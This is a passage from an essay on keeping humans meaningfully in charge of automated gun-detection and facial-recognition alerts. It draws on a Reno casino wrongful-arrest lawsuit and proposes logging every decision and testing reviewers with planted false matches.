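A person with the authority to stop the process must also have a way to reach whoever is about to act. The reviewers at Kenwood High School cancelled the gun alert, but officers still arrived with their weapons drawn. Pressure from superiors can also make the authority meaningless. Biometric Update's *Reno PD liability in facial recognition arrest lawsuit comes down to training* reports that a former security guard swore, in a lawsuit over an arrest at a casino in Reno, Nevada, that staff had minimal training and were under constant pressure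 to make arrests based on face alerts.

The same lawsuit shows why records matter. The guard said up to half of the alerts were false, while the casino's security director said about 10% were. A log of every alert, with what the staff decided and what turned out to be true, would show who was right. Court records also show that a police detective concluded the arrest was wrongful, and that she was ordered not to write a report saying so.

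Such a log could do harm if it recorded reasons only for overrides. An officer who has to explain rejecting an alert, but not accepting one, will find it easier to accept. Recording reasons for both would avoid this and let researchers find the people whose overrides are usually right, as they did for a minority of bail judges.

Police could then test their reviewers as airports test screeners, by slipping known false matches in among the real ones. A reviewer who wrongly confirms 5% of lookalikes has only about a 5% chance of rejecting 60 planted ones in a row. A perfect score on 60 would therefore be fairly good evidence that her error rate is below 5%.

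That test would still measure only how well she compares faces, and nobody could clear Owen Hale by comparing faces. Testers could instead plant a full case file about an innocent lookalike and arrange for his employer to tell any detective who calls that he was at work. They would count how many detectives called the employer before asking for a warrant.
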